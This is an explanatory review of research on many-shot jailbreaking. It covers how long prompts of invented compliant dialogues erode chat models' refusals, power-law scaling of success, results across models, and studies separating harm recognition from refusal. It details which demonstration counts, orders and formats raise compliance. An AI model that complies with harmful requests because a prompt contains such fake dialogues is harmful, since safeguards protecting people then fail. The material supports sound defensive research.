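# Many-shot jailbreaking and whether it erodes harm recognition or only refusal

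## What many-shot jailbreaking is and what is being asked

Many-shot jailbreaking is a method of getting a chat model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then adds a new harmful request, the target request, at the end. Each question-and-answer pair is called a demonstration, or "shot", and an attack uses tens to hundreds of them. A model that would refuse the target request on its own becomes more likely to answer it as the number of demonstrations grows, and the increase follows a power law. Anthropic published a summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, in April 2024, after briefing other AI developers. Anil, Durmus and colleagues presented the full study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference the same year.

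The attack works on models from several developers. It is less clear whether a model under attack still recognizes that the target request is harmful but no longer refuses it, or no longer recognizes the harm at all.

### How a chat model reads a conversation

A large language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes how probable each possible next token is, adds one, and repeats. Chat models work the same way. Developers first train a "base" model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on text formatted as messages, but to the model a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers. Software called a chat template joins the messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking.

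Most chat models distinguish three roles: system, user and assistant. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes what a model learns about each. Text under the system tag carries authority because training rewards the model for obeying it. Text under the user tag can contain anything, including typos, rudeness and harmful requests. Text under the assistant tag usually shows the model's own approved behaviour, which is to follow the user's instructions within limits on harmful output. But the tags are ordinary tokens, and the model has no separate record of what it wrote, so it can mistake an assistant turn written by an attacker for its own.

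The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. Within this window, models can adopt a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, define it as giving the model a set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) and a new input x, for which the model produces the y that fits. For example, given a list of English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will supply the French without being told to translate.

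Refusals come from safety training. Developers fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant behaves as they want, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens replies that score well. The trained model answers ordinary questions and refuses harmful ones. In many-shot jailbreaking, safety training makes the reply likely to open with an apology, while what the model learns from the pattern in the prompt makes it likely to open with the start of an answer.

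### The attack and its forerunners

Attempts to mislead models with examples predate long prompts. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) listed "few-shot hacking" among the known types of jailbreak. In their example, a model is asked to label sentences as positive or negative. The attacker supplies a few examples with the labels reversed, and the model adopts the distorted task. This version has no invented assistant and no harmful request for the model to refuse.

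Wei and colleagues came closer to the later attack. They put a few harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, before the target request, and reported that this worked against GPT-4 on 81% of requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. They also reported that adding examples of an assistant refusing cut the success rate of a different attack on Llama 2 from 21% to zero. Examples in the prompt can therefore make a model more or less likely to refuse.

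Anil and colleagues extended the method to hundreds of demonstrations. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256, on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. The earlier success with a few examples involved different models and requests, so the two results don't conflict. The plain form of the attack requires API access, because consumer products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

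Longer context windows made the discovery of many-shot jailbreaking possible. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more. The longest attacks Anil and colleagues ran with harmful requests used nearly 70,000 tokens, and the share of harmful answers was still rising at that length. A prompt that long would not have fit in Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens.

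One of their tests does not measure harm recognition. The user asks something innocent, and the demonstrations show an assistant replying with insults. The request is harmless, so a model that copies the insults has not misjudged it. Only the tests with harmful requests can show whether the model still recognises harm.

Newer models are still vulnerable to the attack, to varying degrees. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), the success rate rises with the number of harmful demonstrations in every model tested. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found large effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing almost as often with up to 128 demonstrations in the prompt.

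### Harm recognition and refusal

Suppose a shop assistant sells beer to a fifteen-year-old boy. The assistant may have seen how young he was and sold it anyway, because the others at the counter had been doing so all evening, or may have thought he was twenty. The sale looks the same from outside, but in the first case the assistant recognised the problem and did not refuse, while in the second the assistant saw no reason to refuse. An assistant can also refuse without seeing a problem. A cautious one might turn away a thirty-year-old woman who has left her ID at home, even while believing she is old enough.

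Harm recognition means that a language model identifies a request as harmful, either in its internal state or in its stated judgement. Refusal means that the model declines to answer, and the term also covers the internal signal that causes it to decline. At each token and layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept such as harmfulness in this vector. They can get the stated judgement by asking the model whether a request is harmful.

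Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), used both methods and found that models encode harmfulness and refusal along different directions in their hidden states. The hidden states represented some harmful requests as harmful even though the model answered them, and some harmless requests as harmless even though it refused them. Refusal is the harder of the two to define. Researchers often count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry", but a reader commenting on the forum post of the same name objected that a model which answers "No" to a question has not declined anything. The person who replied conceded that the internal refusal signal may produce the words of a refusal more directly than it produces a decision to decline.

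Evidence from model weights supports the same conclusion. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the parameters that contributed most to harmful answers, excluded those needed for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero, roughly 0.0005 to 0.001% of all parameters. The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers under several jailbreaks but could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain the danger. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training builds a refusal "gate" in front of abilities that it leaves largely in place. Because their experiments change the model's weights, which a prompt cannot do, they show only that recognition and refusal need not fail together.

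### Three possible answers

The simplest possibility is that the demonstrations weaken refusal but not the model's recognition of harm. The hidden states at the target request would then be much the same with or without the demonstrations, and the model would call the request harmful if asked. Only the signal that normally leads to a refusal would fade, somewhere between the end of the request and the start of the reply.

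Roleplay jailbreaks, which wrap a request in a persona and a scenario, show this pattern. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two. When the attack succeeded, the difference stayed strong at the request but shrank at the tokens that open the assistant's reply. Adding the missing part back at those tokens restored refusals, which is good evidence that its loss helped cause the compliance. Unlike a roleplay prompt, many-shot jailbreaking gives the model no instructions, so it may work differently.

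On the second account, the model stops recognizing that the request is harmful. Its hidden states come to represent the request as harmless, it describes the request as harmless, and it no longer refuses because nothing triggers a refusal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) proposed this hypothesis for some jailbreaks and found partial support for it. The harmfulness signal dropped most clearly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. In Qwen 14B, the drop was less pronounced but one attack still succeeded on almost 97% of requests, so a loss of recognition cannot be the whole explanation there.

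Jailbreaks differ in how they affect a model's refusal and harmfulness signals. *HARC* (2026) compares three while the model is still processing the prompt. DAN, a persona that can supposedly "do anything now", suppresses the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, lowers the harmfulness signal even though the refusal signal is active. CodeAttack, which recasts the request as a programming task, suppresses both, and its prompts end up close to harmless ones. The first two answers are therefore both possible, and results for one attack may not apply to another.

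The third answer is that the model may continue the text as the assistant shown in the prompt, which has a settled character and helps with anything. Ackerman and Panickssery write that the model responds "as if it were the 'fake' assistant". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a statistical version of this idea, in which each example is evidence about a hidden concept, such as a persona, and the model updates its estimate as examples arrive. If this is right, the model's stated judgement and the reading of a probe may both change with the role, but the knowledge that the request is harmful is still there and would show once the role ended.

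A probe's reading can follow the role a model is playing, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) observed in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted probes for factual truth and for ethics on Google's Gemma 3, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. After a few exchanges the probes' readings had flipped, so that false answers registered as factual. To rule out that the probe was merely tracking which answer the situation called for, they fitted a second factual-truth probe that stayed correct on opposite day. Its readings also flipped in longer conversations where the model appeared to make strange claims about itself, but only for questions on the topic of the conversation. When a script had the model argue both sides of a debate, the readings switched with the side it was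 playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-playing and not of changed knowledge. Replaying a script from another source had much the same effect as the model's own conversations, and a many-shot prompt is also such a script. They did not test harmful requests or show that the flipped representations cause the answers.

This third possibility makes the other two harder to tell apart. If a probe classifies the target request as harmless, the model may have lost recognition of the harm or changed role. The same is true if the model itself calls the request harmless, because it is asked after hundreds of turns showing a compliant assistant and may be answering as that assistant. A better test would ask about the request from outside the role, or switch the role back and check whether the judgement returns at once. The role could also be that of an assistant that knows a request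 is dangerous and helps anyway, which would call the request harmful when asked, as the first answer predicts.

### Why the difference matters

If the model's internal harm signal remains intact during the attack, developers can use it to detect harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that measures harmfulness from the model's hidden states. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it classified 75% of prompts correctly for the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. If the model no longer recognizes harm, this kind of detector fails too, and developers need another way to detect harmful prompts. If the model is playing a role, the detector may work on short prompts but give misleading results on long ones.

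Restoring refusal is harder than detecting harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a monitor using the harm signal that survived the attack caught every attacked harmful request and raised no false alarms. Strengthening that signal inside the model raised refusals of harmful requests to 71–83% at best, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless ones. Chowdhury and colleagues' repair, which put back what the attack had removed at the start of the reply, suggests that the result depends on what is added and where.

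The answer also bears on what safety training achieves. If a model recognises harm but complies anyway, the remedy is to tie its behaviour more firmly to that recognition. Teaching it more about which requests are dangerous would do little good. If the model no longer recognises the harm, training needs to preserve its ability to do so throughout a prompt that may contain hundreds of dialogues.

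## How success grows with the number of demonstrations

### The first measurements

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023, using three sets of questions. The first set contained malicious requests in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A model without harmlessness training wrote about 2,500 questions for each category, and the researchers checked 200 from each category by hand. The second set contained yes-or-no questions that test for personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third set was the insult test, whose questions are innocent.

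Claude 2.0 also judged the replies to the malicious requests. Given about a dozen labelled examples, it sorted replies into refusals and potentially harmful answers, and it matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases. Each row below gives the share of malicious requests that received a harmful answer. The target requests were the same at every prompt length, so the differences between rows come from the number of demonstrations.

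| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack almost never worked with 8 or fewer demonstrations. Most of the growth came after 16, and success rates in all four categories were still rising at 205, although the rate for discrimination had risen only three points since 128. Anil and colleagues write that the attack works "consistently" with 256 demonstrations, but they do not mean that it works on every request. At 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to about a quarter of the deception requests and about six in ten of the violent or hateful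 ones.

The attack worked with fewer demonstrations on the other two sets. With about 8 demonstrations, half of Claude 2.0's replies were insulting, and with 256, more than 90% were. On the personality questions, the model gave the malign answer almost every time once the prompt held more than 128 demonstrations.

The comparison of different developers' models used only the psychopathy questions. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B all adopted the psychopathic answers with around 128 demonstrations or fewer. Agreeing with an unpleasant self-description is a much smaller lapse than explaining how to commit a crime, so this result does not show that the five models would answer the malicious requests at the same rate.

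A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of 200 requests. PAIR, the most successful attack in HarmBench's own tests of this model, reached 2%. GPT-4 judged the many-shot replies, while HarmBench's own classifier judged the PAIR replies. The two judges agreed on 91% of 200,000 sample replies, and where they disagreed, GPT-4 usually rated the reply harmless, so the gap is not explained by GPT-4 being quicker to count a reply as harmful. However, the replication tested the same model as the original experiment and came from the same group of researchers.

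### Negative log-likelihood

When the success rate is close to zero, measuring it can miss large changes in the probability of a harmful reply. Suppose that ten extra demonstrations raise this probability a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A researcher who tries 500 requests will most likely see only refusals, with or without the extra demonstrations.

Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model considered a harmful reply that they had prepared in advance. The model does not have to produce the reply for this to work. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over many target requests and many sets of demonstrations:

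NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

Here q₁, a₁ to qₙ, aₙ are the questions and answers in the n demonstrations, q\* is the target request, a\* is the harmful reply, and E is the average. A reply that the model is certain to give scores 0, and less likely replies score higher. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million scores 13.8 and one in ten thousand scores 9.2, so the score shows a change that 500 trials would miss. In all four categories of malicious requests, the score was already falling over the first few demonstrations, where the table shows success rates of about zero.

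The measurement also takes little compute. Because the model computes a probability for every token, a single pass through a prompt with 100 demonstrations gives the likelihood of the second answer after one demonstration, the third after two, and so on. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which Google did not offer at the time, so its models are missing from the comparison.

The score depends heavily on the length of the reply because it is the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, scores about 460. Scores in the hundreds are normal for the malicious requests, whereas a single "yes" or "no" scores about ten at most. Even when a long reply has a high score, the model may still give an equally harmful answer in other words rather than refuse.

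A falling score can also be misleading, because in most of the experiments the prepared replies came from the same collection as the demonstrations. A model that picks up the demonstrations' tone and layout will assign the prepared reply a higher probability, even if it has become no more likely to comply. The yes-or-no questions largely avoid this problem, and the success rates provide a check for the malicious requests.

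### The power law

On all three sets of questions, the average score followed one formula:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets where the score starts, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as demonstrations are added. K is a floor that the score approaches but never crosses.

When K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n. With logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. A single demonstration corresponds to log n = 0, so the line meets the vertical axis at log C, which is why Anil and colleagues use the term "intercept". When K is above 0, the line bends and levels off.

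In an invented example, K = 0, C = 10 and α = 0.5, and the attack counts as successful once the score falls to 1. For a one-word reply, a score of 1 means a probability of about 37%. The attack then needs (C/1)^(1/α) = 10² = 100 demonstrations. Doubling C to 20 raises the number to 20² = 400. Keeping C at 10 and halving α to 0.25 raises it to 10⁴ = 10,000.

| Demonstrations | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.25 |
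|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | **1** | 2 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.5 | **1** | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **1** |

After one demonstration, the model with the doubled C scores 20 and the other modified model scores 10, which makes the first look safer. By 25 demonstrations the order has reversed, so a test with short prompts would favour the wrong model.

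If Anil and colleagues' prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens were the ones with 205 demonstrations, each demonstration took up about 340 tokens. An attacker would then need roughly 136,000 tokens for 400 demonstrations, which fits easily in a context window of a million tokens, and 3.4 million for 10,000. The distinction matters for defence because the safety training that Anil and colleagues tested mostly raised C and hardly changed α.

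A large enough K would stop the attack altogether. In the invented case, any K of 1 or more keeps the score above the threshold at every length. For long replies, though, a positive K doesn't prove that the model is safe, because K also includes uncertainty about wording. Even a model that always complied would not reproduce one particular text with certainty.

The formula fails when n is small. At n = 0 it gives an infinite score, although a model assigns some probability to a harmful reply without any demonstrations. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a bounded version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which equals C + K at n = 0 and becomes an ordinary power law once n is well above the constant n_c. It fitted the psychopathy questions well even for small n, though they acknowledge that the extra adjustable constant could account for the better fit.

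Anil and colleagues suggest using the law to forecast the prompt length an attack will need. This assumes that the line continues beyond the few hundred demonstrations they measured. The forecast also describes an average over many requests, so it cannot give the prompt length at which a model will answer a particular request.

### Larger models

Anil and colleagues attacked several Claude 2.0 family models of different sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. Attacks on the larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of success, and their exponents were larger. A difference in exponent is the more serious kind. In the worked example, the attack succeeds after 100 demonstrations on a model with α = 0.5 and after 10,000 on one with α = 0.25. Larger models are probably more vulnerable because they are better at learning from examples in general, including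 harmful ones.

The pattern does not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues looked at TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There they could fit all sizes at once with a formula in two parts:

NLL(n, N) = Cₙ·(1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

N is the number of parameters in the model. The first part depends only on the demonstrations and the second only on model size, so a larger model has a lower floor but learns from examples at the same rate. The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions.

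Models from different developers also differ in more than size. The result from the Claude 2.0 family compares models with similar training, so it does not imply that a large model from 2026 is easier to attack than a small one from 2024. Measurements suggest that newer models are harder to attack, presumably because their developers trained them differently.

### The same curve without any harm

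The power law also appears outside jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on questions from six public datasets on logic, common sense and general knowledge, using solved questions as demonstrations. The negative log-likelihood of the expected answers fell along power laws as the number of demonstrations grew.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" presents some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, anything that stops a model from learning harmful behaviour from its prompt may also stop it from learning a user's preferred format or an unfamiliar task.

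The shared curve suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't establish one, because very different processes can produce power laws. Anil and colleagues derive one in two ways from a simplified model of in-context learning. The comparison is also between a base model doing harmless tasks and a safety-trained model answering harmful requests. Finding the same internal components active in both cases would be much stronger evidence.

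The power law can't show whether harm recognition fades or only refusal, because it describes only how probable a reply is. A harmful reply becomes more probable in either case, so a model that still recognized the request as harmful could produce the same curve as one that no longer did.

### Repeated attempts follow a different law

Another power law in research on jailbreaks looks much like this one but describes something else. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker submits slightly altered versions of the same request until one gets through. The quantity on the horizontal axis is the number of attempts, k, and each attempt is a fresh prompt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the relationship as

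−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a·k^(−b)

The form is puzzling because, for a single request, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 4 in 100,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential pattern for each of the 159 HarmBench requests they checked.

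The power law comes from averaging across requests, some of which are very hard. If p is 0.0001, a thousand attempts will still all fail about 90% of the time. As k grows, the easy requests drop out quickly and the average increasingly reflects the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the number of requests with a very small p is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild assumptions, only if it is. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a curve that fell faster than any power law. This fits the explanation, because every request succeeded against it within the available attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests.

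Even for repeated attempts, the power law may not be fixed. A later paper, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), reports experiments with about 10,000 attempts on open-weight models of intermediate size, in which the success rate did not follow a single power law. At high numbers of attempts, it changed to exponential behaviour. This change was consistent with the limited size of the test set, which has a hardest request and therefore no even harder ones to keep slowing the rise in the average success rate.

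Many-shot jailbreaking changes the odds of success within a single prompt, whereas Best-of-N jailbreaking gives the attacker more independent attempts at the same odds. Only the many-shot scaling law therefore describes a change in the model's behaviour, and any explanation based on lost harm recognition would have to account for that change.

The two laws also average over requests differently, so their exponents cannot be compared. Suppose a model answers one request with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.0001. The average success rate is about 0.45, and its negative logarithm is 0.8. Anil and colleagues' formula instead takes the negative logarithm of each probability and then averages, which gives 4.7.

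### Newer models

The models Anil and colleagues tested are now several generations old. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful recent figures on undefended models, measured as a baseline for a defence. On HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, attacks with 32 demonstrations succeeded 10.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test with longer prompts, the success rate at 256 demonstrations reached 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Both rates rose with the number of demonstrations but remained far below Claude 2.0's rate with 128.

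The small open-weight models did much worse, but the paper contradicts itself about their results. The table gives 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, both with 32 demonstrations. In the text, Llama-3.1-8B reaches its highest rate of 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, and Qwen2.5-7B climbs from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number rises from 32 to 256. Qwen2.5-7B cannot have scored both 22.0% and 39.5% with 32 demonstrations on the same test. The table may list each model's highest rate under the wrong heading, in which case the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro may also come from longer prompts.

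According to the text, the attack succeeded no more often on Llama-3.1-8B with 256 demonstrations than with 64. Success rates therefore do not always keep rising with more demonstrations, even though Claude 2.0 showed no plateau. A model with a low success rate for this attack may also still be vulnerable to others. Chen and colleagues also tried Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns, and GPT-4o complied with every AdvBench request.

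The number of demonstrations affected OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B least. Dai and Patel tested it on 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, running each request twice with different random demonstrations. Its compliance hardly changed with up to 128 demonstrations, whereas OLMo-3.1-32B complied more often as harmful demonstrations made up more of the prompt. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B specifically to withstand such prompts.

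A success rate that stays flat as the number of demonstrations grows can have two causes. The exponent may be close to zero, in which case more demonstrations would achieve little. Or C may be so high that the harmful reply is becoming more likely but is still too unlikely to appear, as with Claude 2.0 below 16 demonstrations, in which case a longer prompt might succeed. Dai and Patel counted refusals, which cannot distinguish between the two. Since the model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware could find out which explanation is right by measuring negative log-likelihoods.

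There is less evidence on the most recent closed models. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that short prompts with demonstrations still worked on some requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although the same examples written as plain questions and answers did not. Based on internal and external testing, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newer GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. That statement covers jailbreaks in general, and a long interaction need not contain any invented dialogue, so it does not show how often many-shot jailbreaking succeeds.

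## What the model takes from the demonstrations

In each demonstration, a user asks for something harmful and the assistant supplies it. The answer also has a particular layout, and the assistant comes across as a particular kind of character. After a hundred of these, a model might have learned to comply with any request or, more narrowly, with harmful ones. It might have learned only the layout. Or it might have adopted the character, and could then behave in ways that the demonstrations never showed.

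A standard attack cannot show which of these the model takes from the demonstrations, because every demonstration contains all of them. Researchers have therefore varied one part at a time, by swapping in harmless requests, changing the topic or relabelling the speakers.

### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel built prompts from harmful demonstrations, in which the assistant answers a harmful request, and harmless ones, in which it answers an ordinary request. The assistant complies in both, so a model that had learned only that the assistant complies would treat them alike.

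Dai and Patel tested three hypotheses. Under the total-count hypothesis, only the number of demonstrations matters, so ten harmless and ten harmful ones have the same effect as twenty harmful ones. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, harmless demonstrations have no effect, because the model already answers ordinary requests and learns nothing from more examples of this. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter, though perhaps unequally. Harmless demonstrations might make the model more cooperative in general and so raise its compliance with harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification. They might also lower compliance by reinforcing the picture of a helpful and harmless assistant, which Dai and Patel call dilution.

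The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The 1,404 target requests came from three public benchmarks and did not overlap with the demonstrations. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals disabled generated the answers in both kinds of demonstration, which appeared in the prompt as earlier turns of the conversation. The WildGuard classifier identified refusals, and every other reply counted as compliance, even if it contained nothing dangerous.

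To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the number of demonstrations at values from 4 to 128 and raised the harmful share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. If only the total mattered, compliance would have stayed level. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and at every prompt length the increase was far larger than chance would explain, so these models did not simply learn that the assistant complies.

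The result for GPT-OSS-20B is less clear. Its compliance varied slightly with the share of harmful demonstrations in most of the longer prompts, and Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish harmful demonstrations from harmless ones. But when they drew the harmless demonstrations from a different source, GPT-OSS-20B showed no detectable difference at any prompt length. Neither kind of demonstration affects this model much, so it is hard to tell whether it treats them differently.

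### The effect of adding harmless demonstrations

The second test kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. Dai and Patel fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of compliance, P/(1 − P), from the two counts:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·log(H + 1) + β₂·log(B + 1)

H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of harmless ones. The coefficient β₂ distinguishes the remaining hypotheses. A value near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution.

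The coefficients are easier to judge as changes in compliance rate. The last column below shows the effect of adding 32 harmless demonstrations for a model that otherwise complies half the time, calculated from the formula with natural logarithms.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | A 50% rate after 32 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 35% |
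| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 53% |

Harmless demonstrations clearly reduced compliance in Llama and Gemma. They made no detectable difference to OLMo, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. They increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B by a statistically significant but tiny amount. At its usual compliance rate of about 10%, 32 harmless demonstrations would add roughly one percentage point.

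The position of the demonstrations does not explain the dilution. The harmless ones came first, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the target request. Harmless demonstrations might draw attention away from the harmful ones, which would weaken the attack. But this would not explain why Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations than with an empty context. Harmless demonstrations therefore seem to push the model towards refusal, which fits the idea of a helpful and harmless character. Alternatively, Llama may become more likely to refuse after any long series of dialogues, since Meta has reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks.

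Newer models show some dilution too. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5 on four harmful demonstrations, with and without four benign ones. In the text version of the attack, adding the benign demonstrations lowered the success rate on Gemini-3.5 from 37.6% to 30.1%. The change on GPT-5.4, from 29.2% to 28.6%, was within the margin of error. The two experiments may not be equivalent, because the benign demonstrations in this paper are meant to reinforce safe behaviour and may include refusals, which would give the model a much more direct reason to refuse than answered questions about cooking do.

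### How training changes the effect

The developers of OLMo publish the model at several stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could look for the point at which harmless demonstrations stop mattering. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

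After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so by the same calculation, 32 harmless demonstrations would raise a 50% compliance rate to about 58%. The coefficient was −0.011 after DPO and −0.012 after reinforcement learning, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

OLMo thus at first learned something close to general compliance from the demonstrations. Even examples of help with innocent questions made it more likely to help with a harmful one. This effect had disappeared by the end of the DPO stage. Preference training may have separated the model's willingness to refuse from its general cooperativeness, because it shows good and bad replies to the same request side by side. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the stages differ in their data as well as their method. It also measures only behaviour, so Dai and Patel leave open whether the model's internal representations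 of harm and cooperation separated at the same time.

### The order of the demonstrations

Dai and Patel also arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations in five different orders. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Moving them from the end to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Placing them in the middle, with harmless ones on both sides, had almost the same effect as placing them at the beginning.

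Recent demonstrations influence the model more than earlier ones, so none of the three hypotheses is complete. A model that only counted demonstrations would respond the same way to all five orders. The stronger influence of recent demonstrations is consistent with the model inferring a character, since people predicting how someone will behave next usually give more weight to what that person just did, but it is equally consistent with the model copying the nearest text.

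Whenever the harmful demonstrations move away from the target request, harmless ones take their place, so the experiment doesn't show whether compliance drops because the harmful ones lose influence or because the harmless ones gain it. Llama and Gemma are the models in which harmless demonstrations reduce compliance.

### Copying a format without complying

If the model learned only a format, it would copy the look of the demonstrated answers and comply as a by-product. Dai and Patel tested this by starting every demonstrated answer with the same words, which were the neutral label "Answer:" in one version and a short phrase agreeing to help in the other. They then counted how often the model's own reply began the same way.

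Llama copied the format even when it refused. The neutral label appeared in 86.9% of its refusals and the phrase of agreement in 51.5%, so in about half of its refusals Llama agreed to help and then declined. Its copying was also nearly independent of its compliance. As the harmful share of 64 demonstrations rose from a quarter to three quarters, Llama used the neutral label in 86–92% of its replies. Its compliance, measured with the same mixtures but without the label, rose from 10.5 points below its level with no demonstrations to 17 points above it.

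Gemma, by contrast, began with the phrase of agreement in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides everything it picked up from the prompt, whereas in Llama the format of a reply is separate from whether it complies. The neutral label supports this conclusion less strongly, because Gemma copied it in no more than 3% of replies. Yet the same mixtures of demonstrations, again without the label, raised Gemma's compliance by 34 to 42 points.

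Llama often copies without complying, and Gemma often gives a compliant answer that doesn't copy, so format alone cannot explain the attack. Including the phrase of agreement in the demonstrations raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may help Gemma detect the attack or interfere with how it normally words a compliant answer.

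Many of Llama's refusals open with agreement, so a researcher who judged replies by their first words would record those refusals as successful attacks.

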